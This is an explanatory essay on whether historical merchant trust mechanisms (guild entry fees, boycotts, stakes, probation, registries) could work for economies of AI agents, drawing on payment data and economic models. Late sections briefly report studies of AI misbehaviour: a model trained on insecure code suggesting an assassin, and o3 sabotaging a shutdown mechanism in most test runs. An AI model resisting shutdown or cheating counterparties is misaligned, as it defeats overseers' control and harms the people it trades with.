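# Which historical trade-trust mechanisms could transfer to economies of AI agents

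## What problem did merchants solve, and do AI agents face the same one?

Long-distance trade flourished before courts could reliably enforce its contracts. Between roughly the eleventh and fourteenth centuries, as European and Mediterranean trade expanded in what is called the commercial revolution, a merchant might ship cloth to a port where he could not count on any judge to hear a foreigner's complaint. His representative there, called a factor, sold the cloth and owed him the proceeds. Merchants protected such bargains privately, through shared boycotts, exclusion from the market, liability of a whole community for its members, credit records, payment through intermediaries, and arbitration.

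AI agents are programs, built on an AI model, that make and carry out transactions with little human supervision. Some now buy from sellers they have no practical way of suing, using payments that no bank will reverse. Merchants were in a similar enough position that it makes sense to ask which of their methods would also work for agents.

### The commitment problem

In most trades, one side does its part first. The other side then gains by not doing its own, even if it promised to. Economists call this the commitment problem. It leads to occasional theft, and it also makes honest traders lose business along with dishonest ones, because a side that would have to go first will refuse to trade if it sees the danger.

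Suppose a buyer pays a seller 10 in advance for work that costs the seller 8 to do. The seller earns 2 by doing the work, or 10 by keeping the money and doing nothing. If the two will never meet again, the seller makes 8 more by cheating, and a buyer who realizes this won't pay. Having the seller work first doesn't help, since the buyer can then take the work and keep the 10.

Repeated trade changes the sum. Let δ, the discount factor, be the weight between 0 and 1 that the seller gives to its next trade relative to the present one, including the chance that there is no next trade. An honest seller earns 2 now, 2δ from the next trade, 2δ² from the one after, and so on, which adds up to 2/(1−δ). If cheating ends all the seller's future trade, a cheat earns 10 once and then nothing. Honesty pays when

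2/(1−δ) ≥ 10, that is, when δ ≥ 0.8.

For a perfectly patient seller, δ is the probability of another trade. A δ of 0.8 then corresponds to an expected run of five trades, which yield 10 in total at 2 each. A seller that values the next trade at 0.95 of the present one, and expects a one-in-five chance that it never happens, has a discount factor of 0.76, which is below 0.8, so it will cheat. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the sums, so it is the same for a trade over 10 cents as for one over 10 million.

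It is a strong assumption that cheating ends *all* future trade, because a victim acting alone can withhold only its own business. If the victim is one of ten equal buyers, the seller loses only a tenth of its future profit by cheating, and the discount factor needed to keep the seller honest rises from 0.8 to about 0.98.

Each of the merchants' mechanisms changes a number in this example. In a boycott, the other nine buyers also refuse to trade with the cheat, which restores the threshold of 0.8. Exclusion bars the cheat from the marketplace, so it also loses its trade with buyers who haven't heard of the offence. Group liability makes the seller's community repay the 10, which gives its members a reason to recover the money from the seller or prevent the theft. Credit records inform buyers who never met the victim, from whom the seller could otherwise take a second and a third 10. An intermediary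 that holds the payment until delivery cuts the gain from cheating from 10 to zero, so the seller does better by being honest at any discount factor. Arbitration establishes whether the seller did the work. Without it, a lying buyer could bring all these penalties on an honest seller.

### Agents that act for a known customer

Whether agents face this problem depends a good deal on whose money they spend. An agent's principal is the person or firm it acts for. In consumer shopping, the principal is usually a cardholder with a verified name, and the card networks' existing protections apply to the purchase.

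OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (13 November 2026) describes the most prominent case, a payment tool built with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. It was offered first to ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States. The customer reviews the items and the total, then approves each purchase with a check such as a fingerprint scan. According to The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments*, the card network then issues a substitute card number, which hides the real one from the agent and the merchant, and each approval leaves a record of what the customer authorised. Customers keep their existing rights to dispute a charge.

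Shopping through AI agents is new and still small. In Mynavi News' *Visaに聞く「エージェンティックコマース」の現在地* (2026), Abhijeet Ramesh, a vice-president at Visa Asia Pacific, said that six months earlier hardly any shopping through AI assistants had reached payment, because agents could not navigate merchants' websites. He said people now use agents for travel, groceries, food delivery and cheap electronics. Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026) cites a forecast by the research firm eMarketer that American retail sales completed entirely through agents will total $1.44 billion in 2026. Walmart lets customers cap an agent's spending at $50, $100 or $200, which gives some idea of the usual size of a purchase. Digiday also reports that 67% of customers surveyed by the identity-software company Okta said they were unlikely to let an agent complete a purchase without review.

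Card networks have dealt with this market's version of the 10/8/2 problem for decades. The seller is a registered merchant, and if it takes the 10 and sends nothing, the customer's bank can take the 10 back (a chargeback). Ramesh said the same rules would cover an agent that bought shoes in the wrong colour. The newer difficulty is getting merchants to deal with agents at all. Amazon, for example, has blocked Meta's shopping agent from its site.

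Trade between agents can also have known people behind it. In Project Deal, an experiment described by Tech Times, the AI company Anthropic gave 69 employees $100 each and had agents bargain for them in a classified-ads marketplace. The agents struck 186 deals worth a total of just over $4,000, and employees with more capable models did better. Because the participants were colleagues, the experiment provides little evidence about cheating among strangers.

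### Agents with no identifiable principal

Elsewhere, agents pay from digital wallets that nobody has publicly tied to a name. The most widely used method is x402, a payment protocol that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase launched in May 2025 and named after the web status code 402, "Payment Required". An agent requests something from a server, such as the result of one database search. The server replies with code 402, a price and a payment address. The agent uses its wallet to sign a payment, usually in USDC, a stablecoin (a digital token pegged to the dollar), and repeats the request. A relay service called a facilitator checks the signature, records the transfer on a public blockchain and covers the transaction fee, and the agent receives the data. The agent needs no account with the seller and no human approval.

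A buyer that pays before it can judge what it has bought is in a position much closer to the merchant's. Tech Times points out that stablecoin payments fall outside the card networks' chargeback rules, so a buyer that receives something worthless cannot ask a bank to reverse the payment.

AI agents mostly buy digital services. FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026), summarising an October 2026 report by the blockchain-analysis firm Chainalysis, lists calls to AI models as the largest category, followed by data and search. About 87% of payments were for 10 cents or less. But TFTC's *95% of Agentic Payment Value Now Flows Above $1, Chainalysis Data Shows* (2026) reported in June that payments above one dollar made up 95% of the value on Base, the main blockchain for x402.

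Estimates of this market's size depend heavily on which payments are counted. Tech Times reported that by late April 2026 about 69,000 active agents had made more than 165 million payments worth roughly $50 million. *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), a study for the blockchain-analysis firm TRM Labs, gives a newer total of $52.7 million over 198.9 million payments on three blockchains since May 2025, or about 26 cents each. Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026) used a looser definition, counting every payment of the same technical form in August. It found that almost all of the $2.6 billion had passed through a single bridge, a service that moves tokens between blockchains.

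Even the narrower totals are mostly not trade. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined 136.7 million x402 payments on Base, worth $44.1 million, made between September 2025 and June 2026. Payments by an agent look the same as payments by an ordinary script, so the study instead tested whether the money ever left the payer's group of wallets. In 21% of payments it provably did not, because a wallet paid itself or the funds moved in a closed loop. Another 64% stayed inside a cluster of linked wallets, which might be deliberate padding or the internal bookkeeping of a platform that holds users' money. In one cluster, a single funder seeded 337 wallets that made 31.6 million payments to the same hub, and the hub sent 98% of what it received straight back to the funder.

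That leaves a very wide range for independent trade, from at least $187,861 that reached an outside seller Ling and colleagues could identify from a public catalogue to at most $20.3 million that was not provably fictitious. Hodge tried to pick out the agents by removing self-payments, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left $25.6 million. Between 0.6% and 7.5% of that looked like the work of agents, or roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million over sixteen months. Hodge's own estimate of what agents move, $5,000 to $11,000 a month, fits only the bottom of that range. The strict test behind this estimate may also miss some real agents, because it classifies a wallet that always pays the same price as a script, and many agents may pay that way.

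The shape of this market matters as much for trust as its size. Ling and colleagues found that payments run one way, from many wallets to a few hubs, and that the forty largest hubs share almost no payers. This pattern does not prove fraud, since an honest billing service would produce much the same one, but it shows little sign yet of the many-sided dealing among regular traders on which a merchants' boycott relied. And although the threshold of 0.8 holds for a payment of 10 cents, the cost of enforcing it does not shrink in proportion. Buyers won't spend a dollar to recover 10 cents, so a seller that cheats a hundred thousand of them out of 10 cents each can make $10,000.

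### What it would mean for a mechanism to transfer

Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, observe that private record-keeping and clubs with the power to exclude played a significant role in the commercial revolution, before regulatory states existed. But these institutions "were built by and for human agents", so they conclude that AI agents will need digital institutions of their own. Their survey chapter does not examine each mechanism individually, which leaves open how much of the old design could work for AI agents.

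Here, a mechanism transfers if it keeps its function when something else replaces the human feature it relied on. Exclusion, for instance, makes cheats forfeit their future profits. It relied on expelled merchants having one face and one name, so that they could not easily come back as someone else. A substitute for that feature can look nothing like the original, as long as honesty is still more profitable than cheating in the example above.

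Four human features did the most to keep merchants honest. Stable identity meant that the seller who took the 10 by cheating was the same person who later wanted the next 2 from honest trade. Kinship meant that a creditor could find a trader's relatives if the trader fled. Shame was a private penalty for cheating. If a seller would give up *s* to avoid being known as a thief, cheating gains the seller only 10 − *s*. When *s* is above 8, that is less than the 2 from an honest trade, so the seller stays honest even in the last trade. Entry requirements such as capital, years of training or an admission fee made a place in the market worth keeping.

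Hadfield and Koh point out that states created legal identity. The Qin state in China imposed surnames to make taxation easier, and Athens registered citizens in their fathers' village units and let only citizens own land or go to court over a contract. They note that AI agents have no such system today. Governments could presumably build one for them, as they did for people.

Any substitute must also cope with agents being easy to copy, fast and opaque. An agent's operator, the person or firm that runs it, can start a thousand copies or open hundreds of wallets at little cost, as the cluster of 337 shows. Because agents act fast, a seller can deal with fifty buyers and collect 500 before the first complaint spreads. Today's agents run on models with hundreds of billions of parameters, and Hadfield and Koh write that "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing". They cite an experiment in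 which researchers trained a model to write insecure code, and the model then suggested hiring an assassin to a user with marital trouble. A clean record in one kind of dealing may therefore be weak evidence about another.

Opacity raises the question of who does the calculation in the example. A merchant who cheated chose to do so, kept the money and bore the consequences. With an AI agent, the software makes the choice, the 10 goes to its operator or principal, and the developer that trained the model may have no part in the trade. A penalty deters cheating only if it reaches someone who can change the agent's behaviour, or if the agent itself weighs future losses as the formula assumes. Evidence on whether agents do this is mixed. Hadfield and Koh list several experiments in which language models chose much as textbook economic actors would, and others that cast doubt on whether models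 have stable preferences. Most of these experiments used models that newer ones have since replaced.

Software might do better than people at cooperating when no future trade is at stake. Hadfield and Koh describe theoretical work in which programs can sustain cooperation in a single encounter by reading each other's source code before they act. Merchants could not let others read their intentions in this way. But the result requires code that a counterpart can see and understand, and that condition is hard to meet for a model that its own developer cannot fully explain.

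Much of this is manageable when an agent has a known principal, because there are still identifiable parties behind the transaction. The cardholder and the merchant each have a name, a credit history and something to lose. When an agent uses an anonymous wallet, its counterpart may be unable to find anyone behind it. Hodge notes that people can declare an agent's address as theirs in a registry, but that registration is voluntary and most participants don't use it. An operator whose wallet has a bad reputation can abandon it and open another.

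## Does exclusion deter cheating when a new identity costs almost nothing?

Exclusion fails if a cheat can drop the name with the bad record and return under a new one, a practice usually called whitewashing. A merchant could try this by moving to a distant port and changing his name, but he would have to abandon a position that had taken years of work and a good deal of money to build, and then build another. An AI agent's operator can give it a new wallet in seconds. Exclusion can deter such an agent only if buyers or market operators impose some burden on new identities, and much of that burden falls on honest newcomers.

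### What expulsion cost a merchant

From the thirteenth century, anyone practising a trade in most European towns needed a licence from its guild, the association of masters in that trade. *The Economics of Guilds* (Ogilvie, 2014) reports that the grocers' guild of sixteenth-century Paris charged a journeyman, or trained worker, about nine years' wages to become a master. Two centuries later, the city's furriers charged more than nine years' wages even at their lowest rate, which was for masters' sons.

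Overseas trading companies also charged for entry. According to *The English Levant Company* (Epstein, 1908), the company that controlled English trade with the Ottoman Empire charged a man £25 if he applied within a year of finishing his apprenticeship or turning 26, whichever came first. The fee after that was £50, which a merchant who lost his place in middle age and came back under another name would have had to pay.

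Apprenticeship meant that a new identity took years to establish. Apprentices rarely received wages, and Wallis (2006) notes in *Apprenticeship, training and guilds* that their families often paid the master a premium at the start. Family or friends also commonly signed bonds as sureties for the apprentice's behaviour and honesty. They stood to lose money if he stole, so they had reason to vouch only for someone they knew. A man with an invented past would therefore have had trouble finding sureties.

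A master who had paid a fee of nine years' wages never got the money back, even if he was honest. The fee deterred him from cheating only because he would have to pay it again to return after being excluded. The person who posted a bond could still lose the money, and kept it by behaving well.

None of this deters cheating unless the guild punishes cheats, and Ogilvie finds that guilds typically punished members' poor work too mildly to stop it. A German guild inspector complained in 1660 that cloth was being approved very badly, and that anyone who mentioned it faced "great enmity".

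Agents face few such costs. ERC-8004, a proposed standard for identifying agents on the Ethereum blockchain, gives each agent a token that serves as a lasting name, and customers can attach feedback to it. But *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) points out that the standard does not tie the token to a person or firm that could be held responsible for the agent.

### Why honest newcomers pay

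In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) modeled how cooperation changes when new names are free. Each round pairs members of a large population at random. If both players cooperate, each earns 1. If only one cheats, the cheater earns 2 and the partner loses 1. If both cheat, neither earns anything. After each round, a fixed share of players leaves and newcomers replace them. Everyone can see the full history of every name, but not who is using it.

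If names are permanent, players can easily sustain cooperation by cheating anyone who broke the rules in the previous round and cooperating with everyone else, including newcomers. This fails when players can change names freely, because a cheat can return in the next round as a newcomer and others will cooperate with them. The players could instead agree that everyone will stop cooperating forever after a single offence, a punishment nobody can escape by changing names. But people make mistakes, such as pressing the wrong key, and in a large population somebody makes one in almost every round, so cooperation would collapse almost at once.

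A convention that Friedman and Resnick call "paying your dues" holds up even when players make mistakes. Newcomers cooperate, but established players cheat them just often enough to cancel what anyone could gain by cheating and returning under a new name. If a tenth of the players leave after each round, established players cheat newcomers in about 58% of their meetings, and average earnings fall from 1 to about 0.95 per round.

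The loss is small on average but unevenly spread. A newcomer who meets a cheating veteran ends up 2 worse off than if the veteran had treated them fairly. Only players who stay long enough recover part of this loss, by collecting dues from later newcomers.

Friedman and Resnick also prove that, in a large population with occasional mistakes, no other stable arrangement does noticeably better. An established player is deterred from cheating only if it expects to lose at least as much by starting again as it would gain by cheating. Nobody can tell a returning cheat from a real newcomer, so both must be treated worse than established players. The least wasteful way to create this gap is to transfer money from newcomers to established players. A slow start, in which newcomers first deal only in small sums, wastes more because trade is lost.

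Online traders had developed similar customs without any theory. Friedman and Resnick mention that new sellers on eBay may have to accept lower prices. When people traded cards online for the game Magic, the trader without an established reputation had to send his card first.

### The price of a new name

The same reasoning puts a price on identities in the running example, where a buyer pays 10 in advance for work that costs the seller 8. Suppose a cheat can buy a new identity at once, at a price *c*, and then trade on the same terms as before. By cheating it earns 10 instead of 2, a gain of 8, and afterwards its income is what it would have been anyway. Honesty therefore pays only if *c* is at least 8. This holds however patient the seller is, because the cheat gives up no future trade. (The earlier condition, δ ≥ 0.8, still applies as well. A less patient seller would cheat once and leave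 for good.)

An honest seller needs four trades to earn back a fee of 8, so one that expects to make only three will stay out. The fee also has to grow with the size of the job, because a seller paid 1,000 in advance, on the same margins, gains 800 by cheating, and a fee of 8 would not deter it.

Probation charges newcomers in lost profit instead of cash. Say that a newcomer's first few buyers pay only after delivery, and pay only the 8 that the work costs. The newcomer has no advance to steal and makes no profit. An established seller that cheats gains 8 now, then loses a profit of 2 on each trade while it serves probation again. With δ = 0.95, a probation of four trades costs it

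2 × (0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³ + 0.95⁴) ≈ 7.05,

which is less than 8. A fifth trade raises the cost to 8.60, so five trades deter and four do not. Less patient sellers need longer: six trades at δ = 0.9 and eight at 0.85. At 0.8 no finite probation is long enough, and only permanent exclusion works.

Every honest newcomer gives up the same profits, worth about 9 over its first five trades. That money goes to the buyers, who get the work for 8, and Friedman and Resnick found this kind of transfer the least wasteful. But the newcomer now has to work before being paid, and a buyer with a disposable wallet has as little reason to pay as the seller had to do the work. A cheat could also complete its probation by trading with its own wallets.

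### Why a better reputation can make cheating more tempting

So far we have assumed that every job is the same size. In practice, a seller with a good record attracts more business and so holds more of other people's money. Gatta and colleagues build their model around this effect.

In the model, a seller's reputation has a level *F*, which measures how well customers rate the seller, and a maturity *M*, which measures how much evidence supports the rating. Both run from 0 to 1, and together they determine *v*(*F*, *M*), the volume of business customers entrust to the seller in one period. A seller with a perfect rating from only two sales gets little business, as does a seller with a long record of bad ratings.

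In each period the seller works honestly or takes what it can. Cheating pays

(θ − κS)·*v* − κR.

Here θ is the share of the entrusted volume that the seller can steal. κS, a single symbol, is the stake: a deposit, set as a share of volume, that the seller places in advance and loses if it cheats. Confiscating it is called slashing. κR is the fixed cost of starting again. Honest work pays

*f*·*v* − *a*·κS·*v* − *c*(*q*),

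where *f* is the fee per unit of volume, *a* is what the seller forgoes each period on every unit of money locked in the stake, and *c*(*q*) is the cost of delivering quality *q*. The running example fits this scheme with θ = 1, a net fee of 0.2, a volume of 10 and no stake or restart cost.

After cheating, a seller can keep its name or take a new one. If it keeps the name, its rating drops but its maturity, the length of its record, survives. Under a new name, both fall to a low starting point, which Gatta and colleagues set at 0.01 in their calculations. An established seller therefore loses much more by changing its name. For example, if each new rating counts for a tenth of the average, a seller rated 0.9 that steals everything, receives a zero and keeps its name drops only to 0.81. The paper's formula for volume is the square root of *F* times *M*, where *F* is the rating and *M* is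 maturity, so the seller keeps about 95% of its business if its maturity stays the same.

In an open market, a cheat can keep its old identity or take a new one (whitewashing), whichever leaves it better off. Its punishment therefore can't exceed the disadvantages a newcomer faces, and it reaches that limit only if a proven theft leaves the old identity worth no more than a new one.

A better reputation raises the future fees that a cheat would lose, and it also raises the amount it can steal today. Gatta and colleagues derive which effect wins in a simple case, where there is no stake and reputations change very slowly. Temptation grows with reputation if

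θ(1 − δ) > *f*,

and shrinks if the inequality runs the other way. (They write the discount factor as β.) With θ = 1 and *f* = 0.2, the dividing line is δ = 0.8, the same threshold as in the running example.

The baseline values in the paper are θ = 0.7, *f* = 0.06 and κR = 0.05. With δ = 0.9, the left side is 0.07, just above the fee. In the limiting case where a lost reputation never recovers, the formula predicts that sellers turn dishonest once their volume passes about 0.45, on a scale where 1 is the maximum. A seller with a volume of 0.4 can expect 0.240 from staying honest and 0.235 from cheating. At a volume of 0.5, the figures are 0.300 and 0.305. The restart cost of 0.05 deters the smaller seller but not the larger one, which can steal more for the same cost. Customers who chose the seller with the best record would therefore get the one with the most to gain from cheating them.

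These margins are small, and a little more patience reverses the result. With δ = 0.925, the left side falls to about 0.053, which is below the fee, and a better reputation then makes a seller more reliable.

### How large a stake has to be

In the running example, a stake of 8 on each unfinished job removes the gain from cheating. Gatta and colleagues give a more general threshold:

κS = [θ − *f* − κR/*v*(1,1)] / (1 − *a*),

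where *v*(1,1) is the volume of a seller with a perfect and fully mature reputation. The top line is what such a seller gains per unit of volume by cheating today. It starts with the share the seller can steal, then subtracts the fee it would have earned anyway and the restart cost spread over its business. The division by 1 − *a* allows for the fact that locking up money makes honest work slightly less profitable too.

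With θ = 1, *f* = 0.2 and the other costs at zero, the threshold is 0.8, or a deposit of 8 on a job of 10. With the baseline values and *a* = 0.03, it is 0.59/0.97, so a seller would have to deposit about 61% of everything its customers entrust to it.

Gatta and colleagues call this threshold myopic because it compares only the current period's payoffs. It ignores the future fees that a cheat gives up and whatever the cheat can earn after returning. In the limiting case above, with δ = 0.9 and a reputation that never recovers, the full formula requires a stake of only about 8%. The stake has to be larger where cheats can rebuild their reputations quickly. The myopic threshold also leaves out what a cheat saves by not doing good work, which can be as much as 0.125 per period in the baseline. A stake just above 61% therefore does not guarantee that honesty is more profitable than cheating in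 the current period.

To go beyond the special cases, Gatta and colleagues solved the model numerically on a grid of 300 by 300 possible reputations and measured the share at which cheating was the best choice. Larger stakes and greater patience generally reduced that share. It was also generally smaller when a cheat had to restart under a new name than when it could keep the old one. In a run with δ = 0.9 and slow-moving reputations, raising the stake in steps from zero to 30% of volume eventually removed the temptation to cheat at every reputation. The simple formula closely matched the full solution when new information replaced 0.1% of a reputation each period. As that percentage rose to 20%, the formula became less accurate and temptation no longer rose steadily with reputation.

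In the model, stakes can also partly backfire when *a* is greater than 1 − δ. The cost of locked money then reduces the gains from honest work so much that a bigger stake can make cheating relatively more attractive to a seller with a lot of business. In the limiting case, a bigger stake never makes an honest seller cheat, as long as the fee still exceeds the cost of the locked money. The condition should also be uncommon, since a seller that could earn *a* on its money each period would normally discount the future by about that much or more.

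These results are still theoretical, because Gatta and colleagues chose the values to illustrate the mechanism and left comparison with data from real agent markets to later work. The share of possible reputations at which cheating is profitable also can't be read as the share of sellers who would cheat, because real sellers' reputations may cluster anywhere on the grid.

### Stakes, fees and probation compared

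An honest seller gets its stake back, so a stake is cheaper than a fee of the same size. The seller loses only the interest it could have earned while the money was locked up. Suppose a seller completes 100 jobs a day, stakes 8 on each, and gives buyers a week to complain. It then has 700 stakes locked up at any time, or 5,600 in all. At 5% interest this costs 280 a year, which is trivial for an established operator with a yearly profit of 73,000. A small operator would find it harder to raise the 5,600 deposit than to cover the lost interest.

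Stakes may also slightly lower the quality of honest sellers' work. In the model, raising the required stake never improves an honest seller's quality and may reduce it, because the locked money reduces the reward for winning more business. Gatta and colleagues therefore recommend the smallest stake that still deters cheating.

Entry fees exclude the poor more directly, and may not deter the rich. Friedman and Resnick illustrate this with an example in which money matters a hundred times less to some players than to others. Players stay for ten rounds on average, so taking part is worth at most about 10 to anyone. The fee would have to exceed 100 to outweigh a wealthy player's gain of 1 from cheating, and no poor player would pay that. Sharing the fees among the participants would return the money to a typical player but not to one who stays only briefly. A stake set as a share of volume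 works better when sellers differ in size, because the penalty grows with the amount a seller could steal.

The weakness of a stake, compared with a fee, is that someone has to decide when to confiscate it. Friedman and Resnick prefer fees to bonds partly because a bond needs a central authority that people may not trust. Gatta and colleagues avoid this problem in their model by assuming that every cheat loses its stake and no honest seller does.

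If the judge makes mistakes, the stake has to be larger and honest sellers sometimes lose it. Suppose the judge catches nine cheats in ten but also slashes one honest job in twenty. Cheating then raises the chance of being slashed by only 0.85, so the stake has to rise from 8 to 9.41. An honest seller loses an average of 0.47 per job to wrongful slashing, almost a quarter of its profit. If the judge wrongly slashed one honest job in five, the stake would have to be 11.43 and the average loss would be 2.29, more than the 2 an honest seller earns per job, so honest sellers would leave the market.

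Probation needs no judge of this kind and no deposit, although the newcomer still has to pay for the work before being paid. It suits small operators better than the alternatives, and it can be combined with a stake. In the running example, a stake of 4 halves the gain from cheating, so with δ = 0.95, three probationary trades are enough instead of five.

Friedman and Resnick prefer a system in which an intermediary checks each person's identity and issues them one irreplaceable pseudonym per market. The intermediary need not learn which pseudonym it has approved, a method Friedman and Resnick compare to signing a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper, which copies the signature onto a letter the signer cannot read. Buyers could then trust newcomers from the start, without requiring dues, because a person who lost a good name could not get another. For agents, the limit would have to apply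 to the operator, since copies of a program are not separate people. The system would also give the intermediary considerable power over who may trade.

### Who controls entry

Ogilvie argues that guilds controlled entry mainly to protect members' profits. Their admissions support this. The ribbon-makers' guild of Rouen took less than a tenth of its new masters from its own apprentices. More than half were masters' sons who had served no apprenticeship, and another third had bought special privileges. Most guilds also shut out women, Jews and migrants, regardless of whether they would deliver what they sold. Trade often grew when these barriers fell. After Spain's merchant guilds lost their monopoly in 1778, legal trade expanded hugely in Cuba, Chile, Venezuela and elsewhere in Spanish America.

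The best-known reply concerns the guilds of long-distance merchants. In *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State*, the economic historian Avner Greif argues that these were not simply cartels, since powerful rulers helped foreign merchants set them up. He argues that rulers did so because they gained from the extra trade. Merchants would bring more goods to a port if they could credibly threaten to leave together when its ruler robbed one of them. But a ruler facing a boycott could offer good terms to anyone who broke it, so the threat worked only if the guild could punish its own members.

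Ogilvie argues instead that rulers cooperated because guilds gave them a share of the monopoly profits. She adds that merchants outside the guilds also obtained promises of protection easily. Both accounts can be true of the same guild, because an organisation strong enough to discipline its members can usually keep competitors out too.

Greif's argument does not cover craft guilds, where part of the dispute is whether guilds followed their written rules. *Access to the trade* addresses this by counting how many guild members were outsiders by family or birthplace, using records of more than 100,000 masters in 27 towns and 450,000 apprentices in 21. These counts are better evidence of openness to migrants than the rules are, but they cannot show how many women or poor applicants were never registered.

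The operators of agent markets could use entry requirements in the same way, and outsiders would find it hard to prove because nobody knows the right stake in a real market. In the running example, a stake above 8 would look suspicious because the excess adds no deterrence when every cheat is caught. But the model of Gatta and colleagues gives figures from 8% to 61% of volume for the same baseline, depending on assumptions about the future. An operator could demand 60% where 10% would be enough and defend it as a safety measure.

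Some arrangements would make this more tempting. An operator that keeps the fees and the slashed stakes earns more by being strict. Gatta and colleagues suggest that sellers could stake tokens that have few other uses, because locking them up costs little. If the operator issues those tokens, every new seller has to buy them from it. A company that runs both a marketplace and its own agents could exempt those agents from probation, much as guilds excused masters' sons from apprenticeship.

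Friedman and Resnick saw a similar danger in their scarce pseudonyms. Competing issuers would have to share their lists of who already had a pseudonym, so in practice a single issuer would have a monopoly. They proposed auctioning the role under a contract that fixes the fee and the time allowed to process an application, with regular audits. This might work for issuing names, which is simple to specify, but a contract for deciding who has cheated would be much harder to write.

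Guilds could rely on public courts to fine outsiders and close their shops. The operator of an agent market usually lacks that power, so an agent that cannot meet one market's terms can still take payments through a wallet elsewhere. This limits how much a gatekeeper can charge, unless it controls a marketplace that sellers or buyers cannot do without. Amazon's refusal to admit Meta's shopping agent, whatever the reason, shows that a large marketplace can shut out a competitor's agent. Ogilvie notes that guild rules also pushed many people into illegal trade, where contracts were harder to enforce and fraud was more common. Agents that cannot afford a stake would likewise end up in markets that require none.

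## Who answers for a cheating agent when agents can be copied?

A stake, a fee or a ban has to fall on someone who can change an agent's behaviour. Suppose an agent takes a buyer's payment of 10 and delivers nothing. The buyer could hold this against the instance, the single running copy of the program that struck the deal, but that copy may have shut down a minute later, and its bad record would disappear with it. The account that received the money lasts longer, but the operator can replace it. The operator is the natural target if the buyer can identify it. The other candidates are the model's developer and the model itself. Thousands of honest operators may use the same model, so a bad record attached to it would turn buyers away from all of them.

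### What counts as one agent

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with an imagined case set in 2030. A householder lets an AI assistant speed up a slow internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out a group of small, cheap agents to examine nearby routers. Three months later the FBI arrives, because one of the agents involved has been using a defence contractor's network. By then the small agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the version of the assistant recorded in the logs.

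Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity that the law would need for AI agents. Thin identity links each action to a human principal, much as banks must identify their customers. Thick identity sorts the software itself into lasting units with stable, coherent goals, so that the law can penalize the unit that misbehaved.

Even minimal identifying information about agents is hard to get from the operators who would have to supply it. Operators risk being liable for their agents, so even a careful one would prefer its agents to be hard to trace.

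The case for thick identity is that principals are often the wrong people to punish. They may be abroad, dead or broke. Even a solvent principal can't check every decision an agent makes, since people use agents to avoid having to. Arbel and colleagues compare punishing only principals to a legal system that could punish Wal-Mart, but never the employee, if a Wal-Mart employee went on a murderous rampage.

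To aim a penalty at software, the law has to know which pieces of software share a goal. Arbel and colleagues explain this with two identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't change what Betty does, so the law has to tell them apart. But if each twin is equally happy whichever of them succeeds, Anna will confess to what Betty did and transfer her savings to Betty before a court can take them, so the law can deter them only by punishing both.

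A thousand copies that all earn money for one operator look more like the second pair. If a market excludes one copy, the operator can pass its work to another.

There is little evidence on whether models treat their copies this way. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when told that no other copy of them existed. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that some models extend their self-interest to copies. The evidence is weak because it rests on how models reacted to a change in prompt wording, and newer models have replaced o3.

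Even a reliable test of goals would leave hard cases. An operator can replace an agent's model, instructions and memory one at a time until nothing of the original is left. The operator can also copy the model with or without the agent's memories. Two copies may behave alike while pursuing different goals.

### A company run by software

Arbel and colleagues propose to avoid these puzzles with a new kind of company, the algorithmic corporation or "A-corp", which humans would own and AI systems would run. Like any company, it could hold property, sign contracts and be sued.

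To set up such a company, a person registers it and discloses who owns it. Any later change of owner takes effect only once it is publicly recorded. The owner gives a managing AI the company's master key, a secret code that produces signatures nobody else can forge. Whoever holds this key can spend the company's money and bind it to contracts. The manager can also issue tokens with narrower powers, which might let one copy inspect a network's settings and another spend up to $100.

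A trading partner checks the signature of a company's agent against a public registry, which can also show the limits of the agent's authority. The partner doesn't need to know whether this is the same copy it dealt with yesterday. If the signature is valid, the act is legally the company's own, and the company can't plead that a copy misused its powers. A court can then take compensation from the company's assets. The owner's loss is normally limited to what they invested in the company.

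This gives thin identity, because each signature leads to a company and each company to an owner. Thick identity is supposed to emerge by itself. Agents need money and computing power to achieve anything, so a managing AI has reason to give real control only to systems that share its goals. Companies whose managers choose badly will waste their assets and go bankrupt. Arbel and colleagues expect each surviving company to act like a single agent with coherent goals and to respond to the threat of damages. Nobody has tested this prediction, and the companies that go bankrupt may leave their customers unpaid.

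Limited liability creates a more immediate problem. Suppose an operator sets up 1,000 A-corps, each with capital of 1. Each company takes 10 in advance from a buyer, pays the money out to its owner and goes bankrupt, leaving the buyer with a claim for 10 against an empty company. This fraud would be deterred only if each new company cost its owner at least 8 in fees and lost capital, the same minimum as for any other new identity in the running example. The minimum would be higher if a company took several orders at once.

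Arbel and colleagues reply that registration and capital requirements would discourage people from creating A-corps in large numbers. They add that AT&T has not set up millions of subsidiaries to deal with its customers. But AT&T, unlike a fraudulent operator, has a valuable reputation. Courts can also make owners pay personally if a company has too little capital or exists to hide a fraud, and Arbel and colleagues want them to do so readily. This could help a buyer who has lost thousands of dollars, but someone who has lost 10 cents won't sue.

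The registry could help more cheaply by reporting unpaid debts across all of an owner's companies. Under the proposal, a counterpart would not normally learn who owns an A-corp, just as a shop doesn't need to know who holds a credit card. A buyer therefore couldn't otherwise tell that a new company belonged to someone whose last three had collapsed. With these reports, buyers could avoid such owners without learning who they are.

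Arbel and colleagues cite the legal scholar Lynn LoPucki, who wants to go further and ban businesses run by algorithms because he expects them to be useful mainly for crime. He also worries that they would move to the least regulated countries. Arbel and colleagues answer that governments can control access to things these businesses need, such as American markets and computing power. They propose eventually requiring agents that deal with the public to act through A-corps, and requiring businesses to check the agents' credentials. A business that failed to check could share the liability.

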